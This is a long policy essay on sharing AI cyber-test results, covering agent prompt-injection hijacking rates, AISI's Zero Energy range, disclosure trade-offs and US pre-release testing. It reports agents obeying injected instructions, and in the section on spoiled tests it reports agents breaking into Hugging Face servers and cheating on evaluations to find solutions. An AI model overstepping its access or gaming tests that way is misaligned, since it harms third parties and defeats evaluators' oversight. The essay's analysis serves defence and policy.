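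Operators benefited from the repaired product but did not learn whether they had been at risk. The case also shows that a model's hijacking score is not enough, because the attack depended on flaws in the software around the model, which a test of the model's answers alone would have missed.

### Lessons from the joint exercise

Government testing bodies from eight countries and the European Commission ran a joint exercise to find out how to test agents well (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). Singapore led one strand, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. AISI led the other, which measured agents' attacking skill on small hacking challenges.

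The Singapore strand tested two models on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks contained injected instructions, some had the user ask for something harmful, and others had the user ask for something innocent but risky. One model behaved acceptably in about 46% of cases on average and the other in about 23%. These figures combine all three kinds of task and count refusing an innocent request as a failure, so they don't measure how well the models resist hijacking. The organisers didn't name the models because they wanted to improve testing methods rather than rank products.

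Agents sometimes resisted injected instructions better in Farsi than in English, probably because they were worse at following any instructions in Farsi. The Canadian team expected this protection to fade as models improve. Some simulated tools were unrealistic, and a few agents wrote that they seemed to be in a simulation. Language models that graded the results disagreed with human graders in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the grader and the language, and were usually more lenient. A buyer should therefore ask whether people checked a vendor's test results.

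In AISI's strand, doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. The Zero Energy runs, which used more than 70 million tokens, show that this finding is specific to the two fairly weak models in the exercise. The advice to check the test environment will stay useful for longer. Signs of technical faults appeared in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's, and a wrong file name in one challenge directly caused 4 failures out of 10. Evaluators of hijacking face the same risk, because they could mistake an agent's failure to open the poisoned document for resistance to the attack.

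### Judging an agent with other tools and permissions

Suppose a water company wants an agent that reads contractors' reports and schedules pump maintenance, and the vendor cites the 0.5% attack success rate for Claude Opus 4.5. This figure is some evidence that the model resists hijacking better than its rivals of the time, because the ranking stayed broadly similar when the researchers reran the attacks. But the company can't assume its own agent will have the same rate, because rates vary with how an agent is used. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 16.2% of attacks succeeded when the model operated a computer through its screen, but 8.9% did when it called software tools. Results also go out of date quickly. When the researchers reran their attacks on the newer Gemini 3 Pro, 16% worked, compared with 45% on its predecessor.

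Limiting an agent's permissions offers firmer protection. If the agent has no way to send commands to the pumps, an injected instruction can't make it do so unless the attacker also finds another flaw. The five-country guidance, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May, tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to give each one the least access it needs. The operator or designer, never the agent, should decide which actions need a person's approval. Organisations should extend an agent's freedom in stages and keep its logs where it can't alter them. NIST (2026) noted in January that some organisations were already limiting agents' access in this way.

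Following this advice can make agents less useful for cyber defence. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) encouraged organisations to keep adopting AI for cyber defence, but warned that agents with access to company systems are vulnerable to prompt injection. An agent that isolates infected machines needs that access to be useful, and its task is not low-risk.

Least access also fails to stop attacks that misuse a permission the agent needs. Most of the harmful actions in the competition were of this kind, such as marking an email about a contract deadline as read so that the user would miss it. The water company's agent must be able to reschedule maintenance, so an attacker might get it to postpone an essential repair. The company could require a person to approve any delay to maintenance on a critical pump. That person should see the proposed change itself, because a hijacked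 agent's summary may leave it out.

The water company should also test its own set-up. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that current evaluations are sensitive to small changes of wording and only partly reflect real conditions. They urge evaluators to share findings. The company could connect the agent to a copy of its scheduling system, with the same tools and permissions, and have a specialist try to make the agent create a dummy work order. The vendor can help by disclosing the exact model version, the permissions the agent had in the vendor's tests, the results for each injected task, and whether the attackers adapted their attacks to the model.

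Even if 300 independent attempts all failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%, by the same calculation as for the 12 Zero Energy runs. At that rate, an attacker making 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The company would do better to set the agent's permissions on the assumption that somebody will eventually hijack it.

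## The case for publishing results with advice for every defender

The water company can take that precaution only if it knows that outsiders can hijack agents. A large operator may learn this from an ISAC or a developer, but most organisations belong to no private sharing group and depend on what testers and governments publish. AISI and the NCSC are the main bodies that publish test results together with advice. AISI says on its website that it shares many of its tools and findings "so everyone can benefit".

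### Why British officials publish

The first argument is that published advice can reach far more defenders than a private briefing. In an open letter to business leaders in April 2026, the UK government warned that criminals would target ordinary companies of every size, because attackers go where defences are weakest. Britain has more than a million businesses with employees, and a private briefing can include only a small fraction of them. Some of the others supply parts or software to utilities or hospitals, so a weakness in a small supplier can put that infrastructure at risk too.

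Publishers also argue that attackers will get these capabilities whether or not anyone announces them. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, expects open-weight models with cyber skills comparable to the Astra models during 2027, according to Help Net Security. He projected that date from past delays, and AISI had cautioned earlier that those delays don't show whether open-weight models will match the latest jumps. But attackers already have useful tools. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* relays an NCSC report of a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The argument only supports publishing material that doesn't speed attackers up. Defenders would lose five months if a published log let criminals do in January what they otherwise couldn't have done until June.

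Finally, a public finding gives a company's board a reason to spend money on security. A security manager who asks for a bigger budget needs evidence, and a government institute with no security products to sell is a more credible source than a vendor. Ministers used AISI's work this way in April. Wired-Gov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* cites AISI's finding that the most advanced models' capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months before. It then recommends a governance code for boards, the NCSC's free Early Warning service, and Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for protection against the most common attacks. If the finding had been classified, ministers could not have quoted it in an open letter, nor could a security manager have shown it to a finance director.

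### From a test result to a list of advice

AISI is largely responsible for testing AI safety in government, according to *Securing the age of AI*, an interview with GCHQ published by BCS, the British computing society. The NCSC works with AISI where that testing overlaps with cybersecurity. For Zero Energy, the NCSC advised on the range and reviewed its security design before the test. On 1 December, the day AISI announced the result, the NCSC published a companion post by Haigh, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

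AISI published its results 18 days after it finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra on 13 November, which is quick for a technical report. But OpenAI had launched the model in mid-November, so other defenders got no head start and heard about the result roughly two weeks after the launch. The delay was less dangerous because the public version had safeguards that the tested one lacked.

Haigh warned that the result doesn't show AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, and said it provides no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, as Infosecurity Magazine reported. In a passage Mathur quoted, AISI added that a real attacker would also have to gain initial access and avoid or outpace anyone monitoring the network.

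Haigh nevertheless thought it possible and "perhaps likely", given the security practices the NCSC often sees, that the newest models working alone could already compromise some British companies' networks. He added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. AISI could not have made that comparison from its test alone, but the NCSC sees real networks when it helps the victims of attacks. His estimate is an expert's judgement, not a measurement, and he didn't say what share of companies might be vulnerable. A company can still use it by asking whether its own defences are better than Zero Energy's.

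Most of the post's practical value lies in its advice. AISI had also included some in April, when it published its results for Claude Mythos Preview:

| Subject | AISI, April 2026 | Haigh, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | Apply them regularly | Deal with vulnerabilities within hours, not days |
| Logging in | Use robust access controls | Use passkeys where possible and multi-factor authentication elsewhere; protect administrators' accounts |
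| Configuration and exposure | Configure systems securely | Take services off the internet if they don't need it, put the others behind a login system or company VPN, and know who owns each one |
| Monitoring | Keep comprehensive logs | Watch continuously for signs of a break-in and respond rapidly |
| Recovery | – | Be able to isolate and restore systems while critical services continue; test backups; rehearse the response |
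| Old systems | – | Replace or disconnect internet-facing systems that nobody can scan, patch or monitor; until then, assume someone may already have broken in |
| Risk assessments | – | Review any that date from 2025 or earlier |

A passkey is a login key stored on a user's device, and an attacker can't steal it with a fake login page. A VPN is an encrypted connection that can let staff reach company systems without exposing those systems to the whole internet.

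The April list is shorter partly because AISI referred readers to the NCSC for the rest. AISI also pointed to a joint post with the NCSC on using AI for defence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*, the suggestions included searching a company's own network for weaknesses, sorting alerts, and automatically blocking traffic or revoking a user's access.

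### Does the test add anything besides urgency?

Haigh acknowledged that none of his advice is new, but said organisations now need to follow it more urgently. The NI Cyber Security Centre's *How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity* had condensed earlier NCSC publications into five urgent steps before the Zero Energy result. A critic could fairly object that the NCSC could have told companies to test their backups without a five-month project.

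The test casts some doubt on parts of the list. Zero Energy already had single sign-on, endpoint protection and a dedicated machine for administrators, yet both Astra models got through. Those measures may still be worth the money, because they may have slowed the agents and nobody was there to respond to alarms. If the result favours anything on the list, it is monitoring and isolation, which the range mostly lacked. That support is indirect, since AISI hasn't shown that a security team would have stopped these agents.

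Real incidents provide better support for the rest of the advice. ITPro reported the NCSC's finding that 88% of incidents at large organisations began with exploitation of public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, or exploitation of remote services. Haigh's advice on exposure, updates and logins addresses these routes directly. The NCSC also found that the recent AI-assisted attacks exploited familiar weaknesses but were faster, more persistent and cheaper than earlier attacks.

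The test does add some support for the timing of the advice. In April, a company with good security could reply that Mythos Preview had beaten only a weakly defended network, and AISI said it couldn't be sure how the model would do against a well-defended one. That reply has been weaker since December. The instruction to review old risk assessments also follows from the results. An assessment from 2025 may assume that only a skilled team could find an unplanned route through a hardened network, but GPT-6.2 Astra did so at a median cost of $168, though it started from a better position than AISI intended.

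It is less clear that urgency changes what companies do. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, blames years of neglected technology and a failure to put basic protections in place. *Cyber chief* (NCSC, 2026) calls for urgent investment after what it terms "tech on the cheap". Organisations that have ignored the same advice for years may lack money or staff, or depend on equipment they can't replace, and another warning won't solve those problems. The government could check whether publication works by comparing how many organisations join Early Warning or obtain a Cyber Essentials certificate before and after each announcement. If the numbers barely changed, the argument about persuading boards would be much weaker.

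### CISA's red-team advisory

CISA was already publishing lessons from human-run attack tests before AI agents became capable attackers. Its advisory of 24 August 2026 came from the exercises described earlier, in which its red team broke into two infrastructure operators and only one noticed the initial intrusion. Bennet (2026) explained in *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* that both operators had asked CISA to test them. After each exercise, CISA gave the operator a detailed private report, and later worked with both to produce a public version.

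The public version has three main lessons for organisations. They should learn what normal activity looks like and refine their alert filters, so that a real intrusion stands out. They should remove the internal divisions and administrative friction that slow a response. They should also use security controls suited to cloud systems, which the Zero Energy range didn't include.

CISA gives the sensitive details to the organisation that can fix them and tells everyone else about the general problem. AISI can't copy this exactly because the company in Zero Energy is fictional. If the agents found flaws in commercial software, the software makers would get the details, as CISA's two operators did.

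The red team also faced real staff. When the second operator's security team isolated the first intrusion, CISA continued from an assumed breach, meaning the testers started as if they had already got in. The Zero Energy agents were in a similar position by accident. The security team also caught some of the later activity. CISA could therefore tell readers something about how defenders detect an intruder and what delays them, which AISI couldn't learn from a range with no defenders.

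But two operators that volunteered for a test may not be typical, and human attackers may leave different traces than agents do. Evaluators could combine the two methods by running an agent in a copy of an operator's network while its real security team watches for alerts. They would then give the operator the full record and publish the lessons.

### What attackers would learn

The main objection to publishing is that attackers can also read anything written for every defender. How serious this is depends on which of the four levels of detail the tester publishes.

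An attacker learns from a headline result which model is worth trying and roughly what it costs to run. The result might tempt a few people who would not otherwise have attempted an attack. But it contains no method, and developers often advertise their models' abilities anyway. OpenAI, for example, had already published its own "Critical" rating for GPT-6.2 Astra. The result also gives defenders a reason to act, so withholding it would probably harm them more than it would hinder attackers.

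The test conditions are slightly more useful to an attacker. Someone who knows that a typical successful run used about 73 million tokens might let an agent keep working instead of stopping it after 5 million. The list of missing defences also shows which obstacles the agent has not yet overcome in testing. But defenders need these details even more, because they can't otherwise tell whether the warning applies to their own network.

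A full run record is much riskier. It shows which routes failed and may contain tools that the agent built. An attacker could give the record to a weaker model as instructions or use it to train an open-weight one. A model that couldn't find the route itself might then be able to follow it. An engineer doesn't need the commands, but would need a more specific summary than Help Net Security's account of AISI's technical report. That account names the fields the agents drew on (protocol analysis, operating-system internals and cryptography) but not what they did at each step.

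Publishing a specific flaw can do the most damage when the flaw is in commercial software. Until a fix exists, most customers can do little except disconnect the product. Even after the maker releases a fix, attackers can compare the old and new versions to work out what changed, then attack customers who haven't installed the new one. NCSC's *UK critical systems at increased risk from 'digital divide'* predicted in May 2025 that AI would almost certainly further shorten the time between when a flaw is disclosed and when attackers first use it.

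In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) tested what attacking and defending agents can do with the same information. They gave three agents crash reports for 209 publicly disclosed flaws in how programs handle memory. Each agent tried both to exploit and to repair every flaw.

| Model used by the agent | Successful attacks | Successful repairs |
|---|---|---|
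| GPT-5.5 | 201 | 178 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 167 | 120 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 | 175 |

Two of the three did better at attacking, and the third did better at repair by a margin small enough to be chance. This is some evidence that detailed disclosure can help attackers more than defenders. However, an attack counted as successful if it triggered the flaw's visible effects, which is far less than taking over a company's network. Repair also has a different definition of success, so the two columns don't measure equally difficult tasks.

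In a separate part of the study, the researchers used five software environments whose flaws had no public solutions. When they told agents where in the source code to look, average repair scores rose in three environments and stayed the same in the other two. Details can therefore help a defender write a repair. But operators rarely write repairs for the software they buy. The software maker writes them and can receive the details privately, which is a good argument for coordinated vulnerability disclosure.

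Waiting for a fix leaves some danger, because the fix may be incomplete. Heldt and colleagues examined 524 intervals in the agents' defensive work after the original attack had stopped working. A different attack still succeeded in 92 of them, or about 18%. Some of those repairs may have been unfinished, and the intervals weren't independent, so 18% is not an estimate of how often commercial patches fail. A software maker should still try several attacks on its fix before agreeing to let the tester publish.

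### The Traffic Light Protocol

Testers don't have to choose between publishing a detail and keeping it secret. Security teams already mark documents with the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), which tells recipients how far they may pass information on. Its labels could suit the different parts of a test result as follows:

| Label | Who may receive the information | Test material that might carry it |
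|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals to whom the sender gives it | A flaw in widely used software with no fix yet |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need it | The full run record |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and clients who need it to protect themselves | Signs of the attack that a security contractor should look for |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, such as an ISAC, but not the public | A step-by-step summary while operators are still fixing weaknesses |
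| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | The headline result, test conditions and general advice |

New Zealand's NCSC marked *The implications of frontier AI models for cyber defence* TLP:CLEAR, a label the paper says is for information with little or no foreseeable risk of misuse.

A TLP label relies on trust. It has no legal force of its own and can't stop a careless recipient from forwarding a file. Organisations outside every sharing group will normally see only TLP:CLEAR material, so supporters of publication have reason to ask testers to review their labels. Once software makers have released fixes and operators have had time to install them, a tester could change a summary from TLP:GREEN to TLP:CLEAR. If nobody sets a date for that review, the summary may stay private out of habit.

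### Published tests can spoil later ones

Openness has a second drawback, even if no attacker reads the report. Developers train models on text from the internet, so if an evaluator publishes a test with its solution, later models may have been trained on the answer. A high score could then reflect memorization rather than the ability to break into an unfamiliar network. Disconnecting the agent from the internet during the test, as AISI did with Zero Energy, prevents it from looking up the answer but can't remove what it learned in training.

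A contaminated test could cause a false alarm for defenders, such as an urgent government warning about a model that had merely memorised one network. It could also make models harder to compare over time, since older models would have taken the test before the answers were public and newer ones afterwards. Heldt and colleagues raise this problem for public tests in general, and it affects their own set of 209 disclosed flaws, because the agents may have seen the published attacks and fixes.

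Secrecy doesn't always last, either. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts models and data, while looking for solutions to a test they were taking. According to Heldt and colleagues, agents also copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. AISI reported the same month that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, though leaked answers are only one way to cheat. Evaluators should therefore search run records for signs that an agent knew the solution in advance, even if they never published it.

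Some researchers respond by publishing their scores and keeping the tests private. Heldt and colleagues withheld the test inputs, the detailed scoring rules and the names of their five nonpublic environments. They had reported some of the flaws privately to the software makers, who had not yet fixed them, so withholding the details protected users as well as the test. *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, from the private evaluator Irregular, similarly reported a significant improvement on difficult private challenges that models had almost never solved before. Readers of either work can learn that capabilities are rising without getting instructions for an attack.

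Withholding material prevents outsiders from checking the work. They have to trust that the tasks were new, that the grading was fair and that no fault in the test helped the agent. Outside checks matter because even a careful review can miss a problem, as one did with the router error that AISI disclosed. An independent body could examine the withheld material and publish its opinion. The NCSC reviewed Zero Energy's design before the test, and a similar review of the run records afterwards could check how the agents succeeded.

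Evaluators can also replace their tests regularly. AISI already plans to change the isolation and starting positions in the next version of Zero Energy, which would make some knowledge of the current version less useful. An evaluator that retires a range completely could publish much more about it, as long as all its flaws have been fixed and a weaker model could not learn from the run records a method that still works elsewhere.

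## The case for testing inside government before release

Even people who want testers to publish their results would keep some run records and unfixed flaws private for a time, so someone has to decide who sees them in the meantime. One answer is that government should see them first, ideally before the developer releases the model, and then pass on what others need.

### What government can do with an early result

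A test shows what an agent can do, but not who is likely to use it or against whom, which intelligence agencies sometimes know. For example, evaluators might find that an unreleased model can reliably break into a certain make of remote-access gateway, while an intelligence agency knows that a foreign group has been studying water companies that use that gateway. Either fact alone might justify a routine notice, but together they justify an urgent warning. The agency can't publish what it knows without revealing to the group that someone is watching it.

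Classified settings also allow more realistic tests. Evaluators can give the agent attack techniques that only intelligence agencies know, or copy a real government network instead of inventing a company, as AISI had to for Zero Energy. Getting results before release also gives officials time to fix their own systems. When CAISI found the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI had already released the product. If CAISI had found them during its early access, no customer would have been at risk.

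Some opponents of regulation also support early testing, as long as it stays voluntary. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, endorsed a proposal by Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier in May 2026. Under the proposal, which would need no new law, developers would share models that have materially new capabilities with CAISI a few weeks before release, and the government would coordinate its response through existing channels. The institute warned that a compulsory checkpoint would eventually become a tool of political power.

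### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos Preview had shown how quickly models were improving at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) gave the departments of the Treasury, Defense (acting through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through CISA) 60 days to set up a testing scheme. They had to consult NIST and several White House offices, but the order doesn't name CAISI.

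The scheme begins with a classified process for benchmarking the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The departments also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The order doesn't specify that threshold. The NSA's director decides which models meet it, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and CISA's director.

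The law firm Ropes & Gray called it a significant choice to put an intelligence agency in charge of this decision rather than a civilian body such as NIST. It also noted that developers may not know in advance whether their models qualify, because the criteria are classified. Secrecy keeps the test out of training data, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the threshold is sensible. The NSA exploits software flaws to spy on foreign targets, so it has a reason not to disclose some of the flaws that AI agents find. The order doesn't say who would decide whether to tell the software maker about a flaw.

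The departments also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help to choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early. The 30 days come before the release to those partners, not before the release to the public. The order therefore creates a sequence of recipients:

| Recipient | What the order offers | When |
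|---|---|---|
| Federal government | Access to the model | Up to 30 days before trusted partners |
| Trusted partners | Early access to the model | After the government's turn |
| Developers and researchers | The government's assessments of models, "as appropriate" | No date |
| Operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities | Security tools and services, including covered models "where appropriate" | No date, though CISA had 30 days to issue directives and guidance |

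Operators may get tools, and perhaps the model itself, but the order doesn't list them among the recipients of the assessments. A large bank could run its own tests on the model, but a rural hospital would get more from a two-page explanation of what the government's testers learned.

An earlier draft allowed the government 90 days. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) quoted David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, who welcomed the cut to 30 days because developers could fit a review of that length around their other launch preparations. He said the framework should apply only to models that are a meaningful step up in cyber capability, not to every new version.

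Thirty days is enough time to run a test but leaves little time to act on the results. AISI published its report on GPT-6.2 Astra 21 days after it started the test runs, and it had already built the range it used. At that pace, agencies would have nine days left before trusted partners got the model, although they could start work on early findings. A federal agency might manage an urgent update in that time, but a water company that can't stop its pumps until the next planned shutdown could not.

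### The framework that nobody outside has seen

The White House said on 3 August that the framework was complete, but declined to publish it. Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) pointed out that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework is not. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) also reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had commented on a draft.

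Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from unnamed people who attended briefings on 4 August. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. Officials from several agencies carry out the review. During it, the model stays in a high-security environment, detailed logs show who uses it, and the developer's employees have limited access.

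Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that officials asked for model versions as close to launch as possible. The test results would then apply to roughly the same product that customers will use. But if testers find a serious problem at that stage, the developer has little time to retrain the model and may have to choose between adding safeguards and delaying the launch.

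These accounts mention no rule for passing results to operators. They don't identify the trusted partners either, so an electricity company can't tell whether it is likely to be one. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It remained unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed who has access to it among the unknowns.

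It is also hard to tell whether developers have used the framework. Nolan reported that the companies at the August meeting agreed to it, but they may not have submitted any models. In late November the White House said it was working with leading technology companies to test advanced models. A wire report of the statement, published by EdexLive as *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring*, named no model or company.

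The best-documented case of this kind predates the framework. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview for a small group of partners, whose identities it shared with the government. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, describes what happened. The episode shows that the government can influence who gets a model first, but it provides no evidence that anyone outside the preview learned what government testers had found.

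### Is it voluntary?

The order states that its testing section does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public use. The department later lifted the controls. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that after this episode no developer could regard a government request as optional. Fortune quoted Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute as saying that the administration was building a "de facto licensing regime".

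This pressure may improve the information defenders receive by bringing more developers into the scheme. But a developer that fears that a bad result will block a launch also has a reason to submit a model late or argue that the model isn't covered. Published rules would reduce that fear, because the developer would know which results lead to which consequences.

Pressure on American companies could not close the largest gap in coverage, because the framework leaves out open-weight models, and Chinese developers have little reason to volunteer for testing. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the AI policy adviser Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The government can still test such models once they are public, but by then attackers have them too, so testing them gives defenders no head start.

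The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that federal systems would become an attractive target if they held sensitive details about many unreleased models together with data on cyber threats. A thief who stole the run records from a classified test would have a guide to attacks that operators had not been warned about. This risk is a reason to keep fewer copies and to delete records once agencies have acted on them, and it applies to private evaluators as well.

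### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI was testing unreleased models before the order. Its predecessor signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and MeriTalk reported that CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026.

These agreements cover testing both before and after release. Before release, evaluators can test a model with its safeguards turned off. Afterwards, they can examine the finished product, including the software around the model, as CAISI did with ChatGPT Agent.

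The agreements also let evaluators from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which Edwards describes as a group of interagency experts on AI and national security. A computer scientist who sees an agent send a command to a simulated substation may need a grid specialist to judge whether the command would black out a town. Agency staff who take part also learn results directly and can start preparing before anyone writes a report. Whether they may warn the operators they work with depends on the confidentiality terms, which aren't public.

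It is unclear how this work fits with the new framework. NIST has only a consulting role under the order, and the NSA's director makes the key decision. A developer might deal with CAISI under its agreement and with a separate group of officials under the framework. If the two groups ran different tests and reached different conclusions, it isn't obvious whose conclusions CISA would receive.

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but NIST doesn't appear to have said what share it has published. At least five are public: a joint evaluation of three DeepSeek models in 2025, and later ones of Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. If these are the only public ones and all five count towards the 40, the share is at most one in eight.

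All five reports concern Chinese models. One likely reason is that CAISI can test open-weight models without confidential access from the developer. Politics may also play a part, because the Commerce Department presented the 2025 evaluation, published by NIST, as part of its work to keep the US ahead in AI. American models appear mainly for comparison. NIST said the evaluators turned off the American models' safeguards for the Kimi K3 comparison.

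The published reports are still useful to defenders, because attackers can use these models too. They also show why independent testing is worthwhile. DeepSeek's own report presented V4 as competitive with leading American models, but NIST reported that V4 did worse on some tests that DeepSeek had left out, including one of cyber skills. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it couldn't have picked the unflattering ones afterwards. But a comparison of models gives only a headline result and some test conditions, so a utility can't use it to decide which connection to close.

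### Testing without showing the secrets

Confidentiality can obstruct a test as well as the sharing of its results. The test can't go ahead unless the government evaluator shows the developer its questions or the developer hands over the model's files. The evaluator may not want to share its questions, because they are classified or because the developer might train on them. The developer doesn't want to hand over the files, because they are its most valuable property.

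CAISI has a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy technology, to work on this problem. Edwards dates it to March 2026 and describes its aim as evaluating AI systems while preserving the confidentiality of data. One established technique for this is a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. A test would go roughly as follows:

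1. The evaluator and the developer agree on the testing program and on what it may report, such as a success rate for each kind of task.
2. The hardware produces a signed proof that it is running that exact program, and both sides check it.
3. The developer sends the model in encrypted form, and the evaluator does the same with the questions. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
4. The program runs the test and releases only the results that both sides agreed on.

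Testing in an enclave keeps the model from the evaluator and the questions from the developer. This separation is easier to maintain for a list of questions than for a cyber range, where an agent works for hours across dozens of machines and the enclave would have to protect all of them, or some information would leak. If an agreement releases only a success rate, evaluators also could not check whether a fault in the test affected the score. They would need the run record, which would probably reveal some of the questions.

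The same idea might eventually help operators. An electricity company could put an encrypted copy of its network configuration into an enclave, where an unreleased model would look for routes to the control room. The company could then receive a private list of weaknesses without showing the developer its network. However, the technique only enforces an agreement about who sees what, so the company gains nothing from the encryption if, under the agreement, only the NSA receives the results.

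### The water utility with no clearance

The main criticism of testing inside government is that the results may stay there. US law requires a security clearance to read classified material, and hardly anyone at a small water utility has one. The federal government can sponsor clearances for some staff at private operators, but a utility with one part-time computer technician is unlikely to be chosen. Even a manager with a clearance couldn't show classified results to the uncleared contractor who configures the firewall.

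Supporters can reply that an operator seldom needs the classified part. The water companies in the earlier example need to know that attackers can get through this gateway, that they should take it off the internet this week, and which signs of a break-in to look for. They don't need to know which model broke into the gateway or how the agency learned of the foreign group. Officials often write an unclassified version of a secret report to give operators the information they need. CISA's public red-team advisory works in much the same way.

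In practice, though, someone has to write the unclassified version quickly, and removing secrets tends to remove the test conditions too. The utility would then have to trust the results without knowing how closely the test network resembled its own. A large operator might hesitate to shut down equipment on that basis.

Some critics would change who runs the tests. Nolan reported that Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to oversee advanced AI so that the public can see and question the agency's work. Civilian oversight would make unclassified reports more likely, but the agency would still need the NSA's help to connect a test result with intelligence about attackers.

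### CISA and the White House task force

CISA is the obvious agency to write such warnings, because it already deals with operators in every sector. On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's approach to AI, including its contacts with critical infrastructure. The next day, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported that CISA was absent from the group. It was still absent on 2 November. Experts said in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) that the group could have trouble working with operators as a result.

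Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists the vice chairs as the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology chief and the director of the federal personnel office. The group has 120 days to report to Trump on subjects including cybersecurity and standards for advanced models. Its remit includes risks to energy, transport and the water supply. Senator Mark Warner welcomed Clayton's appointment, but MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force* reports that he said nobody yet knew whether the role would include reviewing the most advanced models.

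CISA's absence from the task force may matter less than it seems. The task force advises the president and, as far as anyone has reported, doesn't run tests. It is supposed to coordinate with Homeland Security, CISA's parent department. The executive order also gives CISA's director a part in designing the testing scheme and in the Gold Eagle clearinghouse for software flaws. MeriTalk's *CISA Prepares Wave of AI Initiatives Following New Executive Order* reported that the agency's acting director, Nick Andersen, said in June that CISA would be involved in securing advanced models, using AI for defence, and helping organisations adopt it safely. But he said this four months before the task force existed, and a formal role in testing doesn't guarantee that CISA will take part when the president's advisers decide what to tell operators.

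Staffing is a more practical worry. MeriTalk's *Bacon, Walkinshaw Push Congress to Strengthen CISA Amid Rising AI Cyber Threats* reported that CISA had about 1,000 fewer staff than in January 2025. The White House said in a late November statement that CISA had added more than 200 people in critical roles and expected to add over 400 more. If all those hires came after MeriTalk's count, they would replace about 60% of the lost staff. EdexLive's report of the statement mentions the task force but doesn't say that CISA has joined it.

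The task force met on 12 November. Members discussed how to encourage critical sectors to report AI-powered attacks, and how operators could disclose flaws and attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to an administration spokesperson cited by the broadcaster CNA. The 2015 sharing law was partly meant to address that fear. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, described progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information.

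Most of this concerns information that operators and developers would send to the government. Evaluators could use such reports to improve the tests by building ranges around real attacks. But CNA's account mentions no plan to send test results the other way, and operators may be slow to report attacks to a government that tells them little in return.

Two House Democrats, Troy Carter and Bennie Thompson, have proposed giving CISA an AI security task force. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Reintroduce Bill to Create CISA AI Security Task Force* reported that the task force would advise organisations on the risks of using AI and brief Congress twice a year. The bill would give CISA a year after enactment to set it up, so even if Congress had passed the bill on 8 October 2026, the day Carter and Thompson reintroduced it, operators might have waited until October 2027 for advice.

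## The case for developers briefing chosen defenders first

A developer can act sooner than Congress or a federal task force. It sees its own test results before outsiders do, and it can brief the makers of widely used software within days. It can also let them use the model. A software maker that reads AISI's report on Zero Energy learns that agents broke into one simulated network. If it also runs the model on its own code, it gets a list of flaws to repair. Each repair protects every customer who installs it, including hospitals and utilities that received no briefing.

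### How Project Glasswing works

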